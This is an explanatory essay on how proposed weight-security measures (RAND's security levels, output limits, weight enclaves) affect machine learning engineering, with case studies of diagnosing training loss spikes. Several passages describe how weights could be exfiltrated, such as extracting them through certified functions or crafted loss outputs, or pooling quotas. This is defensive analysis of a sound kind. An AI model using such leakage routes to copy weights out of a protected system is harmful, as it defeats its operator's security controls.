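# Machine learning engineering tasks that seem to require raw access to model weights

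## What model weights are and how access to them could be restricted

The weights of an AI model, or its parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. They start as more or less random values, and a training program adjusts them a little at a time, over trillions of words of text, until the model predicts text well. Together with the architecture, the fixed plan of how the numbers combine, they are enough to run the model. Many frontier companies, which build the most capable models of their time, keep their weights secret so that others cannot copy the model. Some security proposals go further and would let even a company's own engineers reach the weights only through narrow interfaces that cannot return a full copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, set out the proposal that later ones build on.

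Restricting access to weights could interfere with ordinary machine learning engineering, much of which begins with loading the weights into a program and using them freely. An engineer who is diagnosing a failed training run, or shrinking a model to fit on cheaper chips, will usually want raw access, meaning the ability to read the weight values or run any code on them, with no limit on the output. RAND holds that most uses of the weights do not require flexible read access to all of them. This claim about how engineers work can be checked task by task, but doing so first requires some vocabulary and a rough sense of how large the different sets of numbers are.

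### Tensors, gradients and number formats

A language model is a stack of layers. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. Every layer multiplies that list by large tables of weights and passes the result to the next layer. Engineers call all such arrays of numbers tensors, whether they are lists, tables or stacks of tables. In the simplest case a layer computes

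h′ = f(W h)

where h is the incoming list for one token, W is a table of weights, and f is a fixed function that bends the result (without it the whole stack would collapse into a single multiplication). If h has 10,000 numbers, W can be a table of 10,000 by 10,000, and that one tensor holds 100 million weights. The lists h are the model's activations. The model computes them afresh for every input, while W stays as training left it.

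After the last layer, one more table turns the final list into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts the logits into probabilities by the rule pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of token i. A sampling program then uses these probabilities to pick the next token. The computation from input to logits is called a forward pass.

Training adds a backward pass. The program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes the loss, a single number that measures the error. It then works back through the layers, using a procedure called backpropagation, to calculate each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights, moves each one slightly in the direction opposite its gradient, and the next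 step begins. At intervals the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state. A checkpoint often includes the optimizer's running statistics so that training can resume after a crash, which can make it several times larger than the weights alone.

These quantities differ greatly in size. At two bytes per number, the activations of the layer described above take 20 KB for each token. A full set of logits over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 200 KB, though the chosen token needs only about two bytes. A full set of gradients is as large as the model, because there is one for every weight. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) calculates that the gradients of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, take 1.342 TB. In ordinary distributed training, each group of chips that holds a copy of the model has to exchange that much data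 with the other groups at every step, perhaps every ten seconds.

How large the weights themselves are depends on how many bits the engineers spend on each one. For a model of one trillion parameters the sizes are these:

| Bits per weight | Patterns a weight can take | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | about 4.3 billion | 4 TB |
| 16 | 65,536 | 2 TB |
| 8 | 256 | 1 TB |
| 4 | 16 | 500 GB |

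The lower rows of the table show the effect of quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. This makes the model smaller and cheaper to run but somewhat less accurate. (In practice small blocks of weights share a scaling factor, which adds a little to the sizes in the lower rows.) RAND notes that 4-bit versions of models, in which each weight has only sixteen possible values, perform decently. A thief can therefore take a usable copy of a model by moving less data than the company stores on its disks.

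A thief might also need to steal less of a model that uses a mixture of experts, a design that many of the largest models share. Instead of one big block of weights in a layer, such a model has many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component that picks a few of them for each token. The company still has to store all the experts, but RAND suggests that even a portion of the weights, such as 25 percent, might provide dangerous capabilities.

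### Why a copy matters and why size helps the defender

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, a very large body of text and many technical tricks. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights can skip this work and expense. The thief would still need the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024.

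The company also cannot control how a stolen copy is used. On its own service, it can monitor traffic, refuse requests and close accounts. It can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machines, and nobody can recall the copy. Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, pointed out that a thief can also remove the safety training that the company added before release.

The size of model weights helps a defender. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and algorithmic insights, the tricks that make training more efficient, can leak through a conversation or a screen that someone else can see, according to a separate RAND report. A terabyte of weights has to be moved over a cable or on a disk, which takes time and leaves traces. Because of their size, a company can also keep the weights in a few guarded places, although Thiergart noted in the same talk that some laboratories still had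 them on researchers' laptops.

One way to restrict access to the weights is an output limit, which caps how much data may leave the system that holds them in a given time. The limit is appealing because it does not depend on recognising an attack. If the wire out of the system can carry only a fixed number of bytes a day, even an intruder who has taken over every computer behind it cannot send out more than that.

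### RAND's permitted interfaces

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system should withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most opportunistic professional attackers. SL3 should protect against criminal syndicates and company insiders, SL4 against the standard operations of the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 against the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority.

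The restrictions on engineers start at SL3, under the heading "Permitted Interfaces". Authorised employees may read the weights up to SL2, but after that nobody may have direct read access to any copy, because it makes copying trivial. Every interface to every copy must satisfy at least one approved constraint. RAND offers three, though a security team may reject some or add others.

Option A is a mediated tool, a service that performs fixed operations on the weights and returns limited results, using functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse. For serving customers, the function takes in text and returns the output tokens or the logits. For fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, RAND proposes two functions. The first performs a forward pass. The researcher sends in embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for the input tokens,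 and receives the results of the final layer. The second performs backpropagation. The researcher sends in gradients for the final layer and receives the gradients of the inputs. Between the two calls, the researcher can compute any loss they like on their own machine. The researcher does not receive the gradients of the weights, which would be as large as the model. RAND does not explain how the weights then get updated, but presumably the update happens inside the service.

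RAND would give only trusted researchers access to this pair of functions, because their outputs can reveal the weights. Suppose the model were a single table of weights, W. If a researcher sent in a list with a 1 in the first place and zeros everywhere else, the forward function would return the first column of W. If W had ten thousand columns, the researcher could recover the whole table in ten thousand calls by moving the 1 each time. A real model has many layers with nonlinear functions between them, which makes its weights much harder to recover, but every output still reveals some information about them.

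RAND warns that a certified function can leak the weights even if it does not copy them outright. Its first example is code that reads a single weight by its index. Somebody who repeats the call for every index has the whole model. In the second example, an engineer may run the model with their own loss function and get back only the loss. If the loss function's code can see the weights, the engineer can make it return the value of weight number 5,000,000 as the "loss". A 32-bit result can hold eight 4-bit weights, so at a thousand calls a second, extracting a trillion such weights would take about four years, or about two weeks if the calls were spread over a hundred accounts. A reviewer who looked at one call at a time would see nothing wrong.

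Under Option B, authorised users may run whatever they want on the weights without having their code vetted, in a secure environment whose total output stays below a limit, for example less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. RAND sketches a server with an input-only connection for uploading code and data, and an output-only connection that sends results at no more than 400 KB an hour. The reasoning is that researchers need freedom but cannot read faster than about 100 bits a second. At that speed, 400 KB an hour is enough for nearly nine people reading continuously. For less predictable work, RAND suggests a monthly quota of 1 GB for each approved researcher, with a hard limit on the number of these accounts, for example 50.

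RAND recommends measuring these limits against the effective size of the weights, which it puts at no more than a tenth of their size in memory. To estimate the effective size, it recommends counting the weights at 4 bits each even if the company stores them at higher precision, allowing for the chance that attackers need only part of a mixture-of-experts model, and assuming that they will find further savings. RAND also says it is unclear whether a small share of the weights, such as 1 percent, would be useful to a thief, and that the approach may fail if much smaller models become dangerous.

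Option C is an isolated network, or in its simplest form an isolated room. Engineers may run arbitrary code and look at unlimited outputs, as long as the computers have no outside connection, interfaces such as USB ports and Bluetooth are disabled, and guards stop anyone from bringing storage devices in or out. People could still carry out information in their memories or on paper, but too little to matter. RAND calls this option promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but it costs more and is difficult to scale.

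RAND would allow at most 100 people to run arbitrary code behind an output limit, 50 to work in the isolated network, and 20 to copy the weights. All permissions would expire unless renewed. Each full copy made for a legitimate purpose, such as a new data centre, would need approval from several people, including a senior executive like the chief information security officer.

At the end of the passage, RAND adds that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model), satisfy none of the three options because they provide full access to the weights. This may be the passage's most expensive implication for an engineering team, since adopting SL3 means replacing or rebuilding everyday tools as well as restricting access to the weights.

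### What fifty quotas add up to

A model with 500 billion parameters takes up 1 TB at 16 bits per parameter and 250 GB at 4 bits. If fifty researchers can each export 1 GB a month, together they can export 50 GB a month, which is enough for a complete 4-bit copy in five months and more than two copies in a year.

RAND's aggregate limit for the same model is less than 1 percent a year. That is under 10 GB at the weights' stored size, or under 2.5 GB if they are counted at 4 bits, as RAND advises. The pooled quotas are sixty times the 10 GB figure, and even a single account's quota of 12 GB a year exceeds it. The server with the 400 KB connection could not supply even one of the fifty quotas, because it sends out at most about 290 MB a month.

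RAND gives all these numbers as examples, so the mismatch shouldn't be treated as an error in a finished design. But the two kinds of limit address different threats. A personal quota restrains one dishonest researcher, who would need almost 21 years to copy out 250 GB. It does much less against an intruder who has taken over many accounts or the program that tracks usage. Only a limit on the total, enforced at the network connection itself, still works in that case, and the personal quotas then have to fit within that total. Ten gigabytes a year shared among fifty people is about 17 MB a month each. That is about three million words of text, more than anyone will read, but less than a tenth of one 10,000-by-10,000 weight table at 16 bits. For the original quotas to fit under the 1 percent limit, the model would have to be 60 TB.

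### The stricter levels and the Weight Enclave

At SL4, RAND would enforce the limit in hardware rather than software. It would physically restrict all continuous output from the protected setup, for instance with low-bandwidth cables, so that the total stays below perhaps 5 percent of the weights a year. This limit is looser than SL3's, but it covers every connection instead of one kind of interface. All traffic also has to pass through specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code and offers only a simple interface for inference (running the model to get answers) and, if necessary, training. That seems to leave little of option B for anyone outside the setup. When the technology is ready, RAND would add confidential computing, in which the processor keeps the weights encrypted against the rest of the machine and runs only audited, signed code. Only vetted applications may run on devices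 with access to the weights, and RAND expects popular machine learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so much outside code.

At SL5 the weights are kept in one of two places. The first is a completely isolated network. Information is rarely taken out of it, and several people must review and approve each transfer. The storage devices used may hold at most 1% of the full weights, and no more than 50 GB a month may leave in total. RAND would have companies leave a production system down rather than connect an outside device to this network to debug it. RAND expects training to happen here, along with research that needs direct access to the weights, such as some interpretability work. The second place is a machine learning version of the hardware security module, a tamper-proof device that certificate authorities use to apply a secret key without ever releasing it.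 The device would only run and fine-tune the model. RAND knew of no existing implementation, and judged SL5 as a whole to be out of reach in 2024.

For the 1 TB model of the example, the various limits work out as follows:

| Limit | Output per year | Time to export a 250 GB copy |
|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour (SL3) | 3.5 GB | 71 years |
| 1 percent of the weights a year (SL3) | 10 GB | 25 years |
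| 5 percent of the weights a year (SL4) | 50 GB | 5 years |
| 50 quotas of 1 GB a month (SL3) | 600 GB | 5 months |
| 50 GB a month from the isolated network (SL5) | 600 GB | 5 months |

Surprisingly, the strictest level, in the last row, has the same yearly allowance as the pooled quotas. At that level, human review of every export has to provide most of the protection, and the cap is a secondary safeguard that becomes more effective as models grow. For a 10 TB model, the five months would become more than four years.

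*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, version 0.1, March 2026) is a later draft standard for the top level. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that wants frontier laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft describes an SL5 Network that has no connection to the outside world and may span several sites. Within this network are Weight Enclaves, isolated segments that hold the most sensitive models, each within a single facility. All work that needs direct access to the weights takes place in an enclave. The draft lists training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal workings.

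The enclave's boundary has a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth, which should prevent theft of the weights even if every other measure fails and nobody notices. Thiergart and colleagues list the exact limit as an unsolved question, and want each organisation to set it based on the size of its models and the threat it faces. They state that this approach assumes the models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. To keep this true, they recommend putting systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave and shrinking results before they leave, for example by aggregating them or by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. Larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted disks.

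The Weight Enclave restricts code more tightly than RAND's isolated room, where engineers may run any code. Only tested and signed code may run in the enclave, and the draft prohibits interactive coding environments, in which an engineer types a command, looks at the result and decides what to try next. Engineers therefore normally work on the weights through audited jobs, which are reviewed and signed programs that run inside the protected system and leave their large outputs there. Signing alone does not prevent every attack, since an attacker may chain approved operations into one that nobody approved. Engineers can still experiment quickly in the outer ring, with lower-risk models and code that has not passed full review. Whether that is enough for debugging depends on whether the bug also appears in the lower-risk model.

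### Where the experts disagree

RAND interviewed 32 people for its report, including government security staff, industry specialists and senior employees of frontier AI companies. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher security levels, especially about measures that reduce productivity. Two of these disagreements directly concern engineers' access.

One disagreement is over how many people should have access to the weights. Some experts insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless that number falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's own caps of 100 and 50 are higher than the first group wanted. RAND argues that better interfaces would ease the dispute, because the more work people can do through constrained tools, the fewer of them need stronger access. That is right, but somebody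 has to build the tools first. Thiergart, a strong supporter of SL5, warned in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalization usual in secret government programmes would reduce the AI industry's productivity too much.

The other dispute, which RAND describes as heated, is about output limits. Some of the experts thought a limit would be an extremely useful safeguard that would hardly disturb legitimate use, while others thought it would be ineffective and impossible to impose without severely harming legitimate use. RAND does not say which uses each side had in mind, and the numbers differ greatly depending on the use.

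Limiting outgoing data is hardest when a company sells access to its model on a large scale, and here the sceptics have a point. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a post that accompanies a paper by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, estimates that OpenAI produces roughly 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model's weights take up roughly 1 TB. A limit loose enough to serve customers would then delay a thief by about a day. A commenter's estimates of 1 to 10 TB a day from each data centre and 1 to 10 TB for the weights give about the same ratio. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that a rack of 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1 at full speed sends out about 1.4 MB of text a second. At that rate, a single rack would use up RAND's yearly SL4 allowance of 5% of the model, or 67 GB, in about thirteen hours.

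Ryan Greenblatt argued in a 2024 Redwood Research post, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, that upload limits are relatively simple to enforce, and that even a loose one forces an attacker to take over a substantial fraction of the outgoing bandwidth. Customers would notice if every answer stopped for a day. A thief who diverted only 1 percent of a terabyte of daily traffic would need 25 days to copy 250 GB, which would give defenders time to respond. Companies can also shrink the legitimate traffic. Rinberg and colleagues losslessly compressed chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size, which would extend their one-day estimate for a theft to ten days. Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic as one of its defences.

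Engineering work differs from serving customers because its outputs don't have to reach a customer. An engineer who wants a loss curve, or a few statistics about a layer, needs only kilobytes, so RAND's limits would hardly matter. The limits do constrain an engineer who wants to export tensors and study them in another program. Five 10,000 by 10,000 matrices use up a 1 GB quota, and at 400 KB an hour, exporting the full logits for two tokens takes an hour. But if the other program can run inside the boundary, next to the weights, the tensors don't have to leave and the limits do little harm. Both camps among RAND's experts could therefore be right, each about different tasks.

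Whether a task needs raw access to weights depends on what the engineer has to read, which could be a few summary numbers, one tensor, or every weight, and on how much of that has to leave the protected system rather than stay there for another program to use. It also depends on whether the engineer could do the task with a mediated tool, through an audited job, or in an isolated room. If none of these would work, the company has to grant an exception, which is permission to bypass the normal interface for that task. Some exceptions release no more than a tensor or two. Others open a bulk-copy path, a route by which a complete or nearly complete set of weights can leave, and the model's security then depends on whoever holds the permission.

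## Diagnosing loss spikes in Kimi K2 and in low-precision attention

When a large training run goes wrong, thousands of chips sit idle or make the model worse, so engineers would understandably want to look at everything at once. Published accounts of such failures often record what the engineers looked at before they found the cause, which lets us test whether they need to see everything.

### What engineers do when the loss jumps

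The training loss at a given step is the average of −log p over all the tokens in that step's batch, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41 percent. The loss normally falls slowly, with small fluctuations. In a loss spike it suddenly jumps, and it may recover within a step or never. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models (no relation to Moonshot's Kimi K2), measures spikes with the score

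z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

where m is the median loss over a recent window and MAD is the median distance of the losses in that window from m. A spike begins when z passes 5. In one of the worst, the loss of the family's largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, went from about 0.9 to about 18. At 18 the model gives the right token a probability of about one in 66 million, which is far worse than picking a token at random.

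The usual responses to a loss spike are to roll back to an earlier checkpoint, skip the data around the spike, or lower the learning rate, which sets the size of the optimizer's steps. When the loss diverged during training of the 175-billion-parameter model described in *OPT* (2022), Meta's engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Hardware failures also forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and the team published its logbook. Google restarted training of its PaLM model from earlier checkpoints and skipped data, according to the review *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026). None of these responses requires anyone to look at the weights. The operator needs the loss curve and permission to restart the job, and the training program loads the checkpoint itself.

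The K2-Horizon team automated much of the routine. Every 30 minutes, a monitor reads only the loss of each step in the last 35 minutes. If the loss is above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and above 1.2 for at least one of them, the monitor restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the spike. The loss history of the entire 450,000-step run takes up 1.8 MB at four bytes a step.

Such a crude monitor can get stuck in a loop of restarts. After the jump to 18, near step 199,555, the run resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that got as far as step 199,538 spiked there again. The run got past that point only after a rollback to step 196,000. A little later it restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 let it continue. The team left this loop in on purpose, because an engineer can infer from repeated failures at one step that the checkpoint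 itself is suspect. Over the whole run, the team rolled back to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one 40 times. The gradient norm, a single number for the overall size of the gradient, rose only in the last ten steps before a spike, so it gave little warning.

Restarting doesn't remove the cause of a loss spike, so someone eventually has to find out what is wrong inside the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that rollbacks stopped the spikes only temporarily. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) skipped the batches that had triggered spikes in small models and reverted the optimizer's state, but this only postponed the next spike.

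### The attention scores of Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot found one such cause before its main run began. Its Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, and the trouble was in attention, the part of each layer that lets tokens draw on one another. For every token, attention multiplies the incoming list of numbers by three tables of weights to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. The score of token j for token i is

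sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query and key lists. A softmax, the same rule that turns logits into probabilities, converts each token's scores into shares that add up to one, and the output is the values mixed in those shares. A layer does this many times in parallel with separate tables, and each copy is called a head.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon, an optimizer that gets more out of each training token than the more common AdamW. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that attention scores explode more often under Muon. In a test run with a 53-billion-parameter model, the largest score quickly passed 1,000. Because the softmax is exponential, a token whose score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much attention weight, so scores in the hundreds can make attention ignore all but one token. According to the paper, scores above 1,000 usually lead to loss spikes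 and sometimes to divergence. The team suspects that Muon is more prone to this because its updates push equally in many directions, and so are more likely to enlarge a weight matrix in directions where it is already large. The score depends on both the query and key matrices, so growth in one compounds growth in the other.

The remedy, QK-Clip, starts from one number per head, the largest score S that occurred anywhere in the batch. After each optimizer update it computes

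γ = min(1, τ / S)

and multiplies the head's query table and its key table by √γ each. The scores then shrink by a factor of γ. With the threshold τ at 100, a head whose largest score was 400 gets γ = 0.25, and both tables are halved. A head below the threshold has γ = 1 and stays as it is. (Kimi K2's heads share part of their keys. QK-Clip leaves that part alone and shrinks the matching part of the query by the full γ.)

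Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike, using QK-Clip to cap attention scores at 100. The largest score climbed to the cap, stayed there, and fell by itself after roughly 30 percent of the steps. About 500 attention heads (12.7 percent) triggered the clip at least once in the first 70,000 steps, and none did afterwards. Moonshot did not repeat the full run without QK-Clip, so nobody knows how many spikes it prevented. The method may not be enough at high learning rates. In *Musec* (2026), small models trained with it still oscillated at a high learning rate, and some failed to converge at the highest one.

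For the question of access, what matters is how little the engineers had to see. Kimi K2 has 61 layers with 64 heads each, so the signal consists of 3,904 numbers per step. The table compares it with other things an engineer might ask for, at the 400 KB an hour of RAND's output-limited server:

| Data from one training step of Kimi K2 | Size | Time to export |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4 bytes | under a tenth of a second |
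| Largest attention score of every head | 15.6 KB | 2.3 minutes |
| Activations after one layer, for 4,096 tokens at 16 bits | 59 MB | 6 days |
| All gradients at 16 bits | 2.08 TB | about 590 years |

The list of scores is about 130 million times smaller than the gradients, but if a step takes ten seconds, sending the full list at every step would still need 5.6 MB an hour, fourteen times what the connection carries. A team could send the list every fifteenth step, or send only the scores above some threshold. QK-Clip needs no connection because it runs inside the training program, which has already computed the scores, and no engineer needs to see them.

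Other recent failures were also visible in a small amount of data. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes another mixture-of-experts model, whose loss spikes coincided with extreme activations in a few experts in the last three layers, although 99 percent of the activations there were below 10. The engineers clamped the values at 16 mid-run, and the loss eventually fell below that of the run without the clamp. DeepSeek's engineers also traced their spikes to outliers in the expert layers, and clamped the values at 10. A monitor could detect such outliers by reporting the maximum and 99th percentile for each expert. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 385 experts in each of its 61 layers, each report would take about 190 KB.

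But Moonshot's engineers knew to check for runaway attention scores, which were already a recognised problem when *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced them in small models. Diagnosing a failure that nobody tracks yet is a harder test, because a team can't have put it on a dashboard in advance.

### Tracing a loss explosion to a rounding error

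For more than two years, people training GPT-2, a small public language model, had reported that the loss exploded after several thousand steps if they used flash attention in BF16. Flash attention computes attention block by block, without storing the full table of scores in memory. BF16 is a 16-bit number format with only seven bits for the fraction, so between 4 and 8 it can represent only multiples of 1/32. Switching to ordinary attention or 32-bit arithmetic fixed the problem but slowed training. Qiu and Yao (2025) worked out the cause in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*.

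The researchers first recorded the exact sequence of data batches from a failed run and reused it in every later experiment. They then turned off the block-by-block processing. The loss still exploded, which ruled out that processing as the cause. Up to this point, they had needed to look only at the loss curve.

Next they looked at the spectral norm of the weight tables, which is the most a table can stretch any list of numbers it multiplies. It is one number per table, and researchers had already linked large values to instability, so a well-equipped dashboard might have included it. It rose abnormally in the attention of layer 2, which located the problem but did not explain its cause. Two reruns confirmed the location. Training failed when only layer 2 used flash attention, and did not fail when every layer except layer 2 used it.

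Inside that layer, Qiu and Yao examined δ, which flash attention uses in the backward pass. For each token, δ is the sum of the products of the attention output O and its gradient. Training was stable when they computed δ with an algebraically equivalent formula that doesn't use O. It was also stable when they computed O in 32 bits and left everything else in BF16, so the instability came from rounding error in O. These experiments again showed only whether the run survived, but no summary chosen beforehand could have replaced them, because each one changed the program. Qiu and Yao then compared the spectral norms of the 12 heads' query tables and found a few outliers. Using precise arithmetic in six heads was enough to save the run. Head 8 had the largest norm, and they concentrated on it.

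Here they did need to look inside tensors. Rounding errors are usually harmless because they point in different directions and cancel out. To see why these did not, Qiu and Yao derived the resulting error in the gradient of the query table:

error = α Σ_T (δ_low − δ_high)[T] · (PK)[T]ᵀ X[T]

The sum runs over the tokens T, and α is a constant. X[T] is the layer's input for the token, and (PK)[T] is the average of the keys, weighted by the token's attention shares. Their product is a table of 64 by 768 numbers, and the difference between the low-precision and high-precision δ determines how much of it goes into the error. The paper plots these tables for tokens 50 and 718 at steps 6,610 and 6,619, and the same columns stand out in each. It also adds up the δ differences over the hundred steps before the failure and finds them consistently positive, so the errors pushed the weights in nearly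 the same direction each time. One of these tables takes about 200 KB at 32 bits, and the running total takes four bytes a step. Neither would have been on a training dashboard, since the total makes sense only to someone who already suspects δ and computes it at both precisions.

The differences were positive because, at token 718 of step 6,619, the gradient and the rounding error were both negative in two of the head's 64 output features, numbers 20 and 29, so their product was positive. Computing only the product of the attention weights and the values in 32 bits also stabilised the run, which narrowed the search to one multiplication. In that multiplication, the error jumped at exactly the positions where the attention weight, before normalisation, was 1, which happens when a score equals the highest in its row. The values in feature 20 were mostly negative, and the sum of two negative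 numbers of similar size can need one more digit than the format has, so the hardware must round it. In the paper's example, the true sum is −4.70399 and BF16 stores −4.71875. The conditions in this layer made such rounding go in the negative direction more often than not. Each list used in this last part of the search has at most 1,024 entries, or 4 KB.

To check the explanation, Qiu and Yao altered the softmax so that the weights stay below 1 when several scores tie for the maximum. The change makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but in BF16 it kept the small GPT-2 stable for 600,000 steps and a medium-sized one for 100,000. They studied a single failure in one old architecture, and say their findings may not carry over to larger models or to 8-bit formats.

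The diagnosis took at least eight modified versions of the training program and a handful of views into tensors, most only kilobytes in size. Once the cause was known, an alarm could detect it, for example by counting the rows with tied maxima. A summary chosen in advance would have led an engineer to layer 2 and head 8 but would not have helped any further. However, everyone who had encountered this failure in the previous two years had complete access to the weights, and that had not been enough to explain it.

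### Faulty chips and faulty code

Some failures start in a chip that computes wrong results without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that Meta attributed six interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. They obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of such faults, and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines trained the same model on the same data, with software that fixed the order of every operation. Any two healthy machines produced identical results, down to the last bit, under this setup, so any difference within a pair had to come from the fault.

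On the worst machine, 2.9 percent of attention outputs were wrong. On most machines the share was below one in 10,000, though single values could be off by a factor of a hundred or more. The gradients changed little, with an error of at most 5.1 percent of the gradient's size. In training from scratch, the loss curves of all 15 machines matched the healthy machine's while the weights drifted steadily away from the correct ones, so an engineer watching only the loss would not have noticed the faults. In some fine-tuning runs the faults caused loss spikes, and one model whose spike came near the end scored zero on the test it had trained for.

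Finding these faults means comparing whole tensors. This is a weaker case for raw access than it sounds, because the comparison takes place between two machines in the same building and its result is a count of mismatches. The large tensors stay where they are in all of the following designs. Ma and colleagues suggest a spare copy of the model that repeats one group's work at every step and compares the gradients. Methods that need less computation may be enough. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flag suspicious updates and recompute only the latest step, which worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that the forward-pass faults that did the most lasting damage were in the computation of queries and keys. Their method kept training close to normal and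 added 1.65 to 6.76 percent to the running time.

The cloud provider can also test the defective machine without the secret model, because its checks include a small training run whose correct results it has computed beforehand. But a defective machine can still pass a test, and monitoring more tensors can make this kind of fault harder to catch. Three of the 15 machines made no errors in the most closely monitored experiment, and another made far fewer there than in a less closely monitored one, probably because the constant comparisons slowed the chips and put them under less strain.

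Bugs in the training software can be just as hard to notice. A large model is split over many chips, and if the program fails to add up the chips' partial results, training continues with slightly wrong numbers. Traditionally, an engineer compares the loss curve with that of a simple one-chip version and, if they diverge, steps through the code comparing tensors by hand. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) automates the tensor comparison. It gives the distributed and one-chip programs identical weights and inputs, runs a single training step, and compares the tensors going into and out of every module.

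The two versions never agree exactly, because they add numbers in a different order. To learn how much disagreement is normal, TTrace runs the one-chip version twice, the second time with its inputs changed by about one rounding error. Much larger differences suggest a bug (in the plotted cases, the bugs caused errors around a hundred times the rounding unit). TTrace then feeds correct inputs to each module separately, which keeps errors from spreading between modules and shows which module is faulty. It found 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM and its companion library, which many companies use for training. For one bug, the loss curves took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3 percent, while TTrace needed 54 seconds.

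TTrace reads every tensor it can access, but those tensors contain nothing worth stealing. It runs on a smaller version of the model and can use random starting weights, because the bugs it detects are in the program and not in what the model has learned. An engineer could therefore run it outside the protected system. It would not have found the flash attention problem, though, which took thousands of training steps to develop.

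### Sending questions in as code

Most of these diagnoses required someone to run new code on the weights, or on tensors computed from them, and to choose that code after seeing the previous result. None required a copy of the weights to leave the machines. An audited job allows this kind of iteration if the review is quick, but a fixed dashboard does not. If a reviewer took one working day over each of the eight modified programs in the flash attention case, reviews would add eight working days to the search. A company with a stalled frontier run would probably switch the suspect operation to 32 bits, accept the slower training, and look for the cause later.

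Much of the waiting is avoidable. Most of Qiu and Yao's changes run a particular operation, in a particular layer or head, at higher precision or with the ordinary implementation. A security team could approve a tool that makes such changes through a few settings and reports norms, maxima and histograms for any tensor the engineer names. The alternative formula for δ would still have needed new code, as would the statistic that Chen and colleagues devised for runs that look healthy for a long time and then fail permanently. They compute the output logits from the same activations in 16 and in 32 bits, and take the typical difference. In their small models, this difference grew by orders of magnitude before the failure. Computing it inside the secure environment returns only four bytes, while doing the comparison outside would require exporting full sets of logits at two tokens an hour.

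Small answers can still leak weights, as in RAND's loss-function example, so the cap on total output must remain in addition to the review.

Visual inspection is harder to replace than calculation. Qiu and Yao plotted their tables and saw that they resembled each other, and an engineer who does not yet know what to look for may want to browse hundreds of plots. Each image might be perhaps 100 KB, so a limit of 400 KB an hour allows only four an hour. The isolated room suits this work better. Published diagnoses probably understate the need for it, since authors tend to leave out plots that revealed nothing useful.

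Engineers can often avoid the issue by reproducing the failure on a smaller, less sensitive model. The runaway scores that worried Moonshot appeared in a model a twentieth of Kimi K2's size. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* shows that two known instabilities of large models also occur in small ones if the learning rate is high enough, and that the same remedies work. Chen and colleagues induced the failures they studied in models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

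The method works best when an engineer already has a suspected cause to test. With unchanged settings, many large-scale failures don't appear in small models. Four of the five smaller K2-Horizon models needed at most 1.2 rollbacks per 100,000 steps. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 3.9, and the flagship needed 13.8 in the first phase of its training and 4.6 in the second. The 32-billion-parameter model needed fewer rollbacks than the 7-billion-parameter one, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. An engineer could not have predicted the flagship's instability from the smaller models.

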